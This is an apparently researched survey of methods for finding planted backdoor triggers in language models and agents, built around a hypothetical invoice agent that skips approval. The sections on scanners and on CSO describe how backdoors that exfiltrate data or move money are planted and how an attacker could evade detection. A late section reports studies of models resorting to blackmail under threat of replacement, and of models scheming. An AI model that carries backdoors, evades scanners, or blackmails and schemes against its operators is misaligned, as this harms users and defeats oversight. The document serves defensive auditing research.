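BAIT reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models with six types of backdoor, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. BAIT also won a round of TrojAI, a long-running backdoor detection competition, with a score of 1.00.

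BAIT needs the model's next-token probabilities at every step, though not its weights. The searcher must also be able to write the start of the model's reply, which many chat interfaces don't allow. BAIT recovers the attacker's output but not the trigger. The output still helps an auditor, because most trigger searches need a known behaviour to look for. Shen and colleagues also tried to find the trigger and output together in a Llama 2 model they had poisoned. They ran four gradient-based optimisers for 1,000 iterations each, but the loss kept oscillating and they found neither.

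The invoice agent would be a hard case for BAIT. The payee and amount change with each payment call, so there is little fixed text to reconstruct. The parts that stay the same, such as the name of the payment tool, also follow one another predictably in an agent without a planted trigger.

### Passages the model knows too well

The trigger itself can also appear in the model's outputs. If the model has learned the trigger and its response as one continuous passage, it may produce the whole passage when given the beginning. Bhasin and colleagues looked for such passages in Llama 2 models from a TrojAI dataset. Their method has two stages before the verification stage discussed earlier in connection with false discoveries.

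The first stage shortens the list of starting tokens. The searcher gives the suspect model and a clean model the same neutral input, a marker for the start of a text, and compares the probabilities they give each possible next token. Bhasin and colleagues kept the 600 tokens whose probability had risen most in the suspect model, about 2% of the vocabulary.

Next, the searcher pairs each of these tokens with a few common opening tokens. The model continues the text from each pair, always choosing the most likely next token. The opening tokens matter because some triggers begin with ordinary words. One trigger in the dataset was a plain sentence about books, and the model completed it from the first two words together but not from either word alone. With four opening tokens, this stage takes 2,400 short continuations.

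Bhasin and colleagues keep a continuation if it contains at least five consecutive tokens that each had a probability of 0.9 or more. Suppose the token probabilities are 0.02, 0.31, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.96 and 0.40. The whole continuation has a probability of only 0.2%, because the model was unlikely to start it, but they keep it because it contains five near-certain tokens in a row.

Verification then reduced the candidates from 69 to 11 in one backdoored model, and from 112 to 67 in another.

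The method perfectly separated six backdoored test models from six clean ones. Random scores would do this only once in 924 tries, so the method works on this dataset. But detecting all six backdoored models is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%. A variant that explored 32 continuations at once needed no opening tokens. It scored 0.97, short of perfect separation, because one clean model contained a passage that looked just like a backdoor.

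The method needs the model's output probabilities and a clean model from the same family. Bhasin and colleagues call the method black-box, but a company that rents its invoice agent probably has no clean model to compare it with.

### Letting the model talk to itself

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, from August 2026, tests a method that needs only text. The searcher sends an ordinary message such as a greeting, then sends the model's reply back as the next message, and repeats this up to ten times. Each message starts a new conversation, so only the text carries over. The searcher hopes the text will drift towards whatever the model saw in fine-tuning and eventually include a trigger.

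The experiment tested six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 opening messages for each. The loops set off a backdoor in five of the six models. They worked for 23 of the 120 message-model pairs (19.2%), compared with one pair when the opening message was just repeated. They also raised two false alarms on clean versions of the models. Stopping after four steps kept all five detections, removed the false alarms, and used 60% fewer queries.

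A low success rate per message can be enough, because the searcher needs only one success. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 20 independent messages with a 19.2% success rate each would detect the backdoor 98.6% of the time. The sixth model reacted to none of its 20 messages. At that success rate, the chance of this is only about 1 in 70. More likely, some models hardly drift towards their triggers, and more messages wouldn't help much with those.

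The setup also made detection easy. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so a model drifting towards its training data was almost certain to produce text like them. A real attacker would use far fewer. Nine-tenths of the backdoor examples concerned stolen credentials, and one of the 20 opening messages, which were all meant to be unrelated to the triggers, asked for help with lost credentials.

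Still, unlike BAIT, a successful loop gives the auditor a complete input that set off the behaviour. The auditor can then mask parts of that input to find the words responsible. But they have to recognise the behaviour when it happens. In the experiment, this meant searching the replies for known malicious strings. For the invoice agent, the auditor could feed its replies back in as invoice notes and check the log for missing approvals.

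### Teaching the model another backdoor

ICLScan, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests how easily a model learns a new trigger from examples in its prompt. The searcher writes a prompt of worked examples in which the model mostly behaves normally, but in a small share, $\alpha$, a made-up cue leads to the harmful behaviour. The searcher then sends new requests containing the cue. A clean model tends to copy the majority of the examples. A backdoored model has already learned to produce the harmful behaviour in response to a cue, so it picks up the new one more readily. ICLScan flags the model if the harmful behaviour occurs more often than a threshold set just below $\alpha$.

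According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Pang and colleagues reported near-perfect precision and recall for ICLScan with only 10 to 20 queries per model. ICLScan works through an ordinary text interface, but the searcher has to know what type of harmful behaviour to demonstrate. It reports only whether the model has a backdoor. Since the searcher invented the cue used in the test, finding that it works gives no information about the attacker's trigger.

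### Asking the model

A simpler approach would be to ask the model what triggers the behaviour. Ge and colleagues tried a version of this in 2025, asking backdoored models to explain their answers. According to the study of output-to-input loops, the explanations were usually logical for clean inputs and often incoherent for inputs with a trigger. In about 17% of the triggered cases, the model named the trigger word as its reason. A detector based on the explanations distinguished clean inputs from triggered ones with up to 98.8% accuracy.

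*Chain-of-Scrutiny*, also from 2025, has the model reason step by step and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. A backdoor links the trigger directly to the output, so the reasoning may conflict with the answer. The method uses only text, and on several datasets it usually caught more than 80% of triggered inputs.

These results are useful to an auditor who already has a suspicious input, such as an invoice that the agent paid without approval. Asking for an explanation takes one query and has a one-in-six chance of revealing the trigger, so it is well worth doing. The model may name a word that had no effect, so the auditor still has to test that word by adding it to and removing it from other invoices. But both methods need the trigger to be in the input, so neither solves the problem for an auditor who has never seen the agent misbehave.

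An auditing agent, a second language model that questions the first and uses the replies to plan its next test, could automate much of this work. It could run the loops, ask for explanations and check each suspected word far faster than a person. But if it can only exchange text with the invoice agent, it has the same evidence as a human auditor, and neither would find a backdoor that has no visible effect until the full trigger appears.

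### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 combines several of these traces and returns candidate triggers as well as a verdict on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it for someone who has the model's files but no training data or clean copy of the model, and who doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour.

**Leaking training examples.** A chat model receives its input in a fixed format, with special markers before the user's text and before the reply. When the scanner gives the model only the markers that come just before the user's text, the model writes a user's message itself, often one it memorised in fine-tuning, followed by a reply. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, to get varied outputs.

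Backdoored models often leak their poisoned training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini with the data used to fine-tune them. The training examples that most often had a close match in the outputs all contained the trigger. Across five model families with a fixed-output backdoor, 54% to 95% of outputs contained the complete trigger. The Llama models leaked the trigger in 68% of outputs but the attacker's reply in only 0.5%, so a leaked trigger may not come with the reply that would make it easy to spot.

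**Finding recurring fragments.** If the model often leaks poisoned examples, the trigger should recur in its outputs. The scanner breaks the outputs into strings of four to six characters, groups outputs that share unusual strings, and keeps strings that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping strings into longer fragments and passes on the fragments from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

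**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It places each sequence $x$ before a few test prompts $p$ and calculates a loss, which should be low for the real trigger:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

$P$ is the set of test prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. Each term measures a different effect of a trigger.

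$L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention is how a model uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the rest of the prompt attended little to them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.

$L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions. A trigger for a fixed reply makes the next token almost certain, which lowers the entropy. The term also penalizes candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, since these lower the entropy without indicating a trigger.

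$L_{\text{div}}$ measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal reply:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1$ to $b_S$ are the tokens of the reply without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of each one with the candidate present, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the term is −0.06 if each of these tokens still has a probability of 50%, and −1.13 if the candidate reduces each probability to one in a million.

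To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the scanner tests the ten candidate triggers with the lowest loss. For fixed-output backdoors, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions with different answers and measures how similar the replies are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it runs a program that looks for known vulnerabilities in the model's code, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles their rate.

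### How well the scanner did

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%, Wilson interval 74% to 95%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models (interval 0% to 23%). One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about studying biology made its replies unusually alike. In three of the five misses, the scoring stage ranked pieces of the attacker's reply above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments.

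These intervals are probably too narrow as a guide to other backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger and fixed reply. For the 39 that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave each model many chances to memorise the trigger. In a separate test on six models with the insecure-code backdoor, which has a different trigger, the scanner detected five.

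The scanner also depends somewhat on knowing what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the largest weight for fixed replies and attention the largest weight for insecure code, and they used a separate test for each in the final stage. Neither test would detect an invoice agent that skips approval but otherwise writes normal replies, so the auditor would have to add one that does. The scanner can find a candidate trigger without knowing the behaviour, but someone has to decide which changes in behaviour count.

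Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of the same fixed-output models and got much lower detection rates than the methods' developers had reported.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
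| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the attacker's real reply, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected 13 of the 36 models, even though Bullwinkel and colleagues put the exact harmful reply in its examples.

The BAIT rates of 43%, 92% and 77% don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6, 12 and 12. They fit 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so each count may include an extra model. This wouldn't change the ranking. The developers of a competing method ran the comparison, and they used models where leaks were common.

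### What would survive behind an interface

The scanner as published needs the model's files, but its four stages need them to different degrees.

Getting the model to leak examples requires control over the exact text it receives. An ordinary chat service adds the markers itself and always closes the user's message before the model starts writing, so the searcher can't get the model to write the user's part. An interface that continues raw text would allow this, although perhaps not with all 510 settings. Self-feeding loops might be a rough substitute, since they also produce text that resembles the training data.

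Finding recurring fragments requires only the leaked text. In the scoring stage, the attention term requires the model's internal values, so it can't be computed without access to the model. Entropy requires the full distribution over next tokens, but many interfaces return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, or none at all. The divergence term requires the probabilities of particular tokens, which may be missing from that short list. The final comparison of replies requires only text.

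A searcher without the scoring stage could test every candidate directly. If the recurring fragments from the invoice agent's model come to 2,000 tokens, they contain about 6,000 sequences of two, five or ten tokens. Trying each one five times in an invoice note takes 30,000 runs, or five hours with a hundred agents in parallel and a minute per run. That is practical, while a blind search would have to cover trillions of combinations. The search therefore depends on the leak, and the scoring stage mostly saves computation.

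*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger, even with full access to the weights. Ranking a list of candidates by their attack success rate did recover it wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, among about 24,000 random tokens. This shows that the trigger is fairly easy to recognise once it is on the list, but not how to get it there.

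### What internal access buys

A searcher who can't get leaks has to build the trigger from single tokens. This is also difficult because many ordinary words produce the targeted behaviour without the backdoor. If a backdoor makes a model label bad film reviews as good, the most effective words to add will be praise. For the invoice agent, a note saying that a manager has already approved the payment might work better than the planted phrase.

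Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, use the model's internal values to remove these false triggers. CSO stands for class subspace orthogonalization. It applies to language models used as classifiers, which choose one of a fixed set of labels. For each possible target label $t$, the search looks for a sequence $z$ that minimises

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

$M_t(z)$ is low when adding $z$ to texts from other classes makes the model confident in label $t$, and it can be computed from the output probabilities alone. The penalty $C_t(z)$ also requires the model's internal values. It compares the direction in which $z$ moves the model's internal representation of a text with the direction from that text towards genuine examples of class $t$. Words of praise get a high penalty because they move the representation of a bad review towards those of good reviews, but a neutral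 phrase that works only because of a backdoor doesn't get a high penalty. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one backdoored model, a word from the trigger ranked 830th of about 30,000 tokens on the first term alone, but second with the penalty. The search then builds longer sequences from the 20 best tokens, as in Li and colleagues' 2025 search on film reviews, and stops when the score no longer improves.

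On a seven-label task with four-billion-parameter models, this search recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens under one way of poisoning the data and all 30 under another. The version without the penalty recovered 5 and 8. Each test used ten models and a three-token trigger, so recovering 25 tokens could mean finding the whole phrase in as few as five models or as many as eight, and recovering 8 means finding it in at most two.

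When the trigger was a single token, both versions found it in all ten models. Output probabilities were therefore enough to find a one-token trigger, but the internal values mattered for finding a phrase. The internal values also reduced false positives. The search flagged all ten clean models as backdoored without the penalty, but only one with it.

An attacker can exploit a weakness in the penalty. Li and colleagues trained ten models with a trigger made of two words of praise, and CSO detected none of them. The attack was less selective, though, because other positive words not used in the poisoning also triggered it, at a median rate of 42%.

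A follow-up, *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to what a text-only searcher could do. In it, the researchers plant backdoors that make a model write a long summary when the user asks for a short one. Anyone can see how long a reply is, so the version of the search without the penalty can score a candidate trigger from text alone.

| | Reply length only | With internal values |
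|---|---|---|
| Tokens recovered, one-token trigger | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tokens recovered, three-token trigger | 7 to 19 of 30 | 24 to 30 of 30 |
| Tokens recovered, trigger that itself asks for brevity | 0 of 20 | 14 to 19 of 20 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 7 to 10 of 10 | 0 to 3 of 10 |

The ranges cover four models and, except for the brevity trigger, two datasets. With reply length alone, the top candidates in one model were words such as "Expanded" and "Detailed", which also lengthen summaries in a clean model. An auditor could cross these off by hand if the list is short. But the false alarms show that finding a word that changes the output does not prove the model has a backdoor.

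Li and colleagues also used their access to the weights to choose the search's settings, which are $\lambda$, the layer of the model to examine, and the threshold for raising an alarm. They fine-tuned copies of the suspect model, planting a backdoor of their own in some, and checked which settings found it. Someone with only an interface to the model would have to guess the threshold.

These searches are slow even with the weights. On a model with 600 million parameters, the classifier version took 1,400 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. For the longer summaries, finding a three-token trigger takes the equivalent of about 51 passes over a vocabulary of 41,000 English tokens, or 2.1 million replies if the searcher tests each candidate on one document. If each run took a minute and a hundred agents ran in parallel, searching the invoice agent this way would take two weeks, not counting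 repeat runs to deal with noise.

But this kind of search may work even when the model doesn't leak its trigger. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the summarising models, they counted only errors in the reply, not errors in predicting the prompt. This trains a model to respond to the trigger but not to write it, so the model should be less likely to reproduce the trigger when it writes freely. An attacker who knows about leak-based scanners could train a model this way to evade them.

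### The methods compared

| Method | Trace it uses | Access and prior knowledge | What it returns | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT (Shen and colleagues) | Each token of the attacker's reply predicts the next | Next-token probabilities, control over the start of the reply, 20 clean prompts | Attacker's reply and a verdict | ROC-AUC 0.98 on 153 models; 43% to 92% detected in Microsoft's test, with one family unfinished |
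| Logit-based inversion (Bhasin and colleagues) | Passages with near-certain tokens | Output probabilities, a clean model of the same family | Candidate triggers and a verdict | 12 of 12 models classified correctly |
| ICLScan | Readiness to learn a second backdoor | Text only; type of harmful behaviour | Verdict | Near-perfect in its developers' tests; 13 of 36 detected in Microsoft's |
| Output-to-input loops | Drift towards fine-tuning data | Text only; a way to recognise the behaviour | A triggering input and a verdict | 5 of 6 models; 19.2% of opening messages |
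| Asking for explanations | The model's account of its answer | Text only; an input that contains the trigger | Sometimes the trigger word | Trigger named in about 17% of cases |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Leaked examples, attention, entropy and changed replies | Model files; a test for the kind of behaviour | Candidate triggers and a verdict | 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, 0 of 13 false alarms |
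| CSO for classifiers (Li and colleagues) | Confidence that the text's meaning doesn't explain | Weights, 50 clean examples, a fixed set of labels | Trigger, target label and a verdict | 25 and 30 of 30 trigger tokens on a seven-label task |
| CSO for reply length (Li and colleagues) | Extra length that the request doesn't explain | Weights, clean examples, knowledge that length is the target | Trigger and a verdict | 24 to 30 of 30 trigger tokens |

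## Triggers made of context, combinations or sequences

Most of the searches so far look for a string, such as a phrase in an invoice note, but some triggers are not a single string. A contextual trigger is a circumstance or a meaning, such as a date, place, language or topic. For example, the invoice agent might skip approval on every invoice written in French. A conjunction is a set of cues that work only together, so the agent might skip approval only when an invoice is in French and dated the last day of a quarter. A sequence is a series of cues that the agent meets at different steps of a run. For example, a phrase in the invoice might lead the agent to open a supplier record, where a second phrase makes it skip approval.

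### Circumstances and meanings

In their experiments on removing backdoors, Huang and colleagues gave the agent a fixed system prompt that recorded the user's name, location and network address. To activate a location trigger, they changed the location and kept an ordinary address; for an address trigger, they did the reverse. For triggers based on language or formality, they left both fields alone and rewrote the user's request. The triggers worked for seven harmful actions, such as deleting a file or transferring money, in about 100% of runs and with almost no false triggers. The agent had also learned to announce the trigger in its reasoning before acting. This made the triggers easy to measure, but a real attacker would avoid it.

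A token search can miss all of these triggers. Adding words to the invoice note doesn't change the location in the system prompt or the address the user connects from. Masking can mislead the auditor when the trigger is a language. If the auditor masks one phrase of a French invoice, the rest is still in French and the agent still skips approval, so no phrase seems to matter. If the auditor keeps masking until only the phrases needed for the behaviour remain, a few French words will survive and look like a fixed trigger phrase. Translating the invoice avoids this mistake.

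Leaked training text helps find some contextual triggers. A location named in a fixed system prompt should recur word for word in the leaked text, so a scanner like Microsoft's might find it. A trigger such as the use of French may be harder to find this way, because the leaked requests might share little except common French words.

Once the auditor thinks of the right circumstance, the search can be short. Huang and colleagues' address trigger covered a block of 65,536 network addresses, and the whole address system has 65,536 such blocks. A hundred agents working in parallel, at a minute per run, could test one address in every block in about 11 hours. An auditor who tried only neighbouring addresses would probably stay inside one block and find nothing. Suspecting that the trigger depends on the network address is harder than running the search.

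When the agent processed an ordinary address without the trigger, tokens related to the address trigger were still prominent in the model's intermediate layers, although the agent then behaved normally. This comes from a single illustrated case. Huang and colleagues also calibrated their method for reading these layers on data that included the backdoor's own training examples, which an auditor wouldn't have.

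### Combinations of ordinary words

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used triggers made of one to five ordinary words from a subject such as livestreaming or Alzheimer's care. When the words appeared anywhere in a request, the agent read the user's stored personal data and sent it to an outside server. Across three models and three subjects, the triggers worked on 94.3% to 98.8% of requests. On 5,000 general requests, the false trigger rate was 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% for longer ones.

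If a trigger requires several words together, testing words one at a time won't find it. A subject with 1,000 common terms has 499,500 pairs, and testing each pair five times would take about 2.5 million runs. But if the words' positions don't matter, a note containing 100 of the terms tests 4,950 pairs at once. About 300 such notes, with terms chosen at random, have a 95% chance of including any given pair, and about 3,100 have the same chance of including any given set of three. When a note triggers the behaviour, the auditor can mask words in it to find which ones are necessary. Like the halving search, this method assumes that the trigger is reliable and that the agent reads a note of unrelated words as it would an ordinary one.

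Zhang and Pei's main results don't establish that their triggers need every word. General requests rarely mention livestreaming software, so a low false trigger rate on them is unsurprising. A stricter test would use livestreaming questions that contain only one of the two trigger words. The harmless examples in the training data contained no trigger words, so nothing trained the model to require both. Kaneko's training data did include incomplete sets of strings, to train the model to respond only to the full set. An auditor might therefore be able to find one of Zhang and Pei's triggers a word at a time.

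In this attack, the outside server can also repeat the trigger words in its replies. Those words stay in the conversation and can reactivate the backdoor on later turns. An auditor who masks only the user's latest message would then not find the cause.

### Cues that arrive in order

A sequence trigger spreads its cues across the agent's run. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a three-step backdoor into agents for WebShop, a simulated online shop. The backdoor makes the agent buy the most expensive item instead of the one the user wanted. The first cue is in the user's request, and the second and third are words on pages that the agent reaches by acting on the earlier cues. If the next cue is missing, the agent goes back and resumes normal shopping.

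For the third step, Qiu and colleagues tested every possible subset of the cues, using a test set of 393 trajectories.

| Cues present at the third step | Harmful action, four text models |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One | 0% to 4% |
| Two | 0% to 1% |
| All three | 95% to 100% |

These results show that all three cues are necessary, but not that their order matters, because no run had all three cues in the wrong order. For a fifth model, which also reads images, one table gives a 100% success rate at the third step and another gives 75%.

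An auditor who inserts the third cue into a request and checks the final purchase will almost never see an effect. The task is much easier for an auditor who can see each tool call, because the first cue alone changed the agent's first action in 99% to 100% of runs. The auditor could find that cue with an ordinary single-cue search, then follow the agent's actions to the pages containing the other cues. Masking also works on a recording of the full attack, provided the auditor masks the earlier steps as well as the latest page.

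Performance on ordinary tasks doesn't reveal the backdoor. The agent AgentLM completed 38% of its shopping tasks before further training, 56% after training on clean examples, and 68% after training that included the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the examples of broken chains, which taught the agent to recover from unexpected pages. However, an agent based on Qwen3-8B completed fewer tasks with the backdoor (10%) than after clean training (18%).

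### Varying the factors together

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the suspected factors. Suppose the auditor suspects that French and the last day of a quarter both matter to the invoice agent. The auditor takes the same invoices, prepares them in both languages and with both kinds of date, and runs the agent 40 times on each of the four versions. These are invented results for how often it skips approval:

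| | Ordinary date | Last day of the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| French | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |

Changing only the language raises the rate by 2.5 percentage points, which is well within chance, and changing only the date has no effect. An auditor who tests one factor at a time would clear both. The interaction between the two factors is

$$85 - 7.5 - 5 + 5 = 77.5 \text{ points}$$

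with a 95% interval of roughly 61 to 94 points.

French raises the rate by an average of 41 points across the two dates, and the date raises it by an average of 39 points across the two languages. Someone who saw only these averages would wrongly conclude that each factor works on its own, so the auditor should report all four cells of the table. Estimating an interaction takes about four times as many runs as estimating an average effect to the same precision, but the interaction here is so large that 160 runs are plenty.

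Each factor with two settings doubles the number of combinations, so ten such factors have 1,024. The auditor can start with six well-chosen combinations, which include every pair of settings from different factors, or with 12, which include every set of three. If one of them makes the agent skip approval, the auditor can change its factors back one at a time to find the cause. A small set can miss a trigger if another factor in the combination suppresses the behaviour. Even running all 1,024 won't reveal a factor that the auditor left off the list.

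### Political terms and insecure code

Factorial tests can also reveal sensitivities that nobody is known to have planted. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), for example, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, 50 coding tasks and changed only the description of who the code was for. It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, which gave 250 responses per description.

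Without a special description, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, far smaller than the effect of a typical planted backdoor. CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%, which is relative to the 19% baseline. Most of the code still had no severe flaws when the political terms were present.

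If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, the 95% interval for the increase is about 1 to 16 points. CrowdStrike picked this comparison out of 120 as an example of a large increase, and about six of the 120 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so the figure probably overstates the true effect.

The pattern across descriptions is more persuasive. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code when the description mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The total of 121 descriptions matches every combination of 12 contexts and nine geopolitical settings, plus 13 named organisations. With that design, each political term would appear in 3,000 responses, enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points. But CrowdStrike didn't publish the rates for each term, or the rates for Tibet alone and an industrial control system alone,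 so readers can't calculate whether those two cues interact.

CrowdStrike used another language model as a judge to score the code. A human checked 85 responses and found that the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Its 9% error rate is about as large as the Tibet effect. If the judge makes the same errors whatever the description, those errors mostly make real differences look smaller. If political terms in the code make the judge more likely to label it vulnerable, the errors could create a difference where none exists.

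CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have linked these terms with negative traits, and that the link spread to coding. CrowdStrike calls this a possible instance of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour on unrelated tasks. Alternatively, the model may write worse code for any controversial client. CrowdStrike's descriptions included organisations run by the Islamic State, which could help test this, but it gives no rates for them.

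*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 differed significantly from a set of mostly Western models on these questions, but not on 100 questions about sensitive topics in American politics. This supports the idea that the model responds differently to Chinese political topics, but the study didn't test code. The copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon showed no such difference on the Chinese topics, so a replication of CrowdStrike's coding result needs to use the same version as CrowdStrike, which ran the original weights directly. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

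### Conflicting goals and the threat of replacement

In its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic tested whether an agent's situation could lead it to harm the company it worked for. The study covered 16 models, according to the software developer Simon Willison. In the best-known scenario, an agent with access to company email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers varied whether the agent's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the agent faced replacement.

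DLA Piper's *agentic misalignment when ai becomes the insider threat* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that either factor alone was enough to cause harmful behaviour and that models behaved ethically with neither. In the invoice table, by contrast, neither factor was enough alone. A press report, *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The rates were lower, but not zero, when the replacement had the same goals as the current model.

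An earlier test of Claude Opus 4 gave a similar result. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when its replacement shared its values, according to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*. But the prompt had also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Researchers would also need to vary this instruction to find out how much the threat of replacement contributes without it.

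*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested similar factors in 400 scenarios and got a different result. It measured scheming, defined as covertly pursuing a misaligned goal. Four models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs when they had neither a long-term goal nor pressure such as a threat of replacement. Pressure alone added only 2 to 8.5 percentage points. A long-term goal alone raised the rates to between 74% and 81%, and adding pressure made little further difference.

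Differences between the scenarios may explain part of the disagreement. Ruan and colleagues designed tasks that the agent could complete without scheming, whereas Anthropic's study removed the ethical options. Ruan and colleagues also selected scenarios in a way that favoured the long-term goal. They ran each scenario with a goal and a hint to pursue it, and kept it only if at least one model schemed, which excluded scenarios where pressure might have caused scheming but the goal did not.

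The automated judge used to score scheming had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall against human labels. These figures are possible together only if the judge labelled every run in the validation sample as scheming, so they give no evidence that it can recognise an innocent run. Some of the 22% to 32% scheming rate measured without a goal or pressure may therefore be false alarms. The judge also counts pursuit of a long-term goal as a sign of scheming, so assigning the agent such a goal could raise its scheming score fairly directly.

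Anthropic says its blackmail results do not reflect typical use of these models. In a 2026 follow-up, it found signs in some runs that the model suspected a test, and says that choosing transcripts without such signs is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. A model that recognises a test might be responding to the artificial setting as well as to the threat. The follow-up also separates ordinary mistakes from cases where the model understands that its goal conflicts with its operator's and pursues it anyway. A factorial experiment can show that a threat changes the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the agent recognised a test, made a mistake or knowingly acted against its operator.

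Researchers could also vary how realistic the scenario is, but they can't vary everything. Anthropic writes that designing these tests involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". The interaction between a goal and a threat may depend on many details that both studies held fixed.

### Looking for a meaning inside the model

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (andrq, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether access to the weights removes the need to guess the factors. The researchers, working at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, assumed that the auditor knows the targeted behaviour and wants to find the meaning that activates it.

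Researchers trained three copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to give a fixed reply to a certain kind of request. The triggers were fruit, fruit together with snow sports, and astrology together with prophetic-sounding language. The models gave these replies to 91% to 96% of test prompts containing a trigger and to at most 1% of ordinary ones.

Their most successful method searches for a small change to the model's activations that makes the model give the known reply to ordinary prompts. It builds this change using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each with a rough label such as "fruit". The labels of the strongest features in the change then suggest what the trigger means.

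This method found all three triggers. For the combined trigger, features for both fruit and snow sports were among the top three. A simpler method, which ranks features by their gradients, found only the snow part of that trigger with ordinary prompts, but found fruit too once the prompts mentioned snow.

Tim Hua planted the astrology trigger as a blind test, and Andrew Qin (andrq) searched for it knowing only the reply. Qin's method gave him a short list of features that included astrology, divine guidance and several irrelevant topics. Even with the model's weights, he needed a factorial experiment to identify the trigger. He wrote sets of prompts with different combinations of these features and checked which sets produced the reply.

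The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers tested whether the methods could start from the model's warning about bananas and identify peanuts as the trigger. They found activation changes that produced the warning, but none of the top features related to peanuts. They also tested an unmodified Llama model on ordinary facts, such as the names of Mars's two moons. The simpler method ranked a Mars feature in its top ten in only one of the three layers tested, and the method that had worked best on the planted triggers didn't find one.

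The successful tests may have been easy because the replies were fixed sentences and referred to their triggers. For example, the fruit model replied that it didn't like fruit. The simpler method still found the fruit trigger when given only the words "I won't answer", so the reference to fruit can't be the whole explanation. The researchers don't know whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to find or their methods are too weak.

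In another experiment, the intended trigger was working from home with slow wifi, but the prompts Qin found that activated the behaviour were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The researchers mostly disregarded this experiment because the training had gone wrong.

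## Whether a working trigger is the planted one

The finance complaints that Qin found are substitute triggers, inputs that set off the targeted behaviour without being the planted trigger. Someone who finds a substitute may still not know the planted trigger or the full set of inputs that have the same effect.

For the invoice agent, the full set is

$$A = \{x : P(\text{skips approval} \mid x) \ge \tau\}$$

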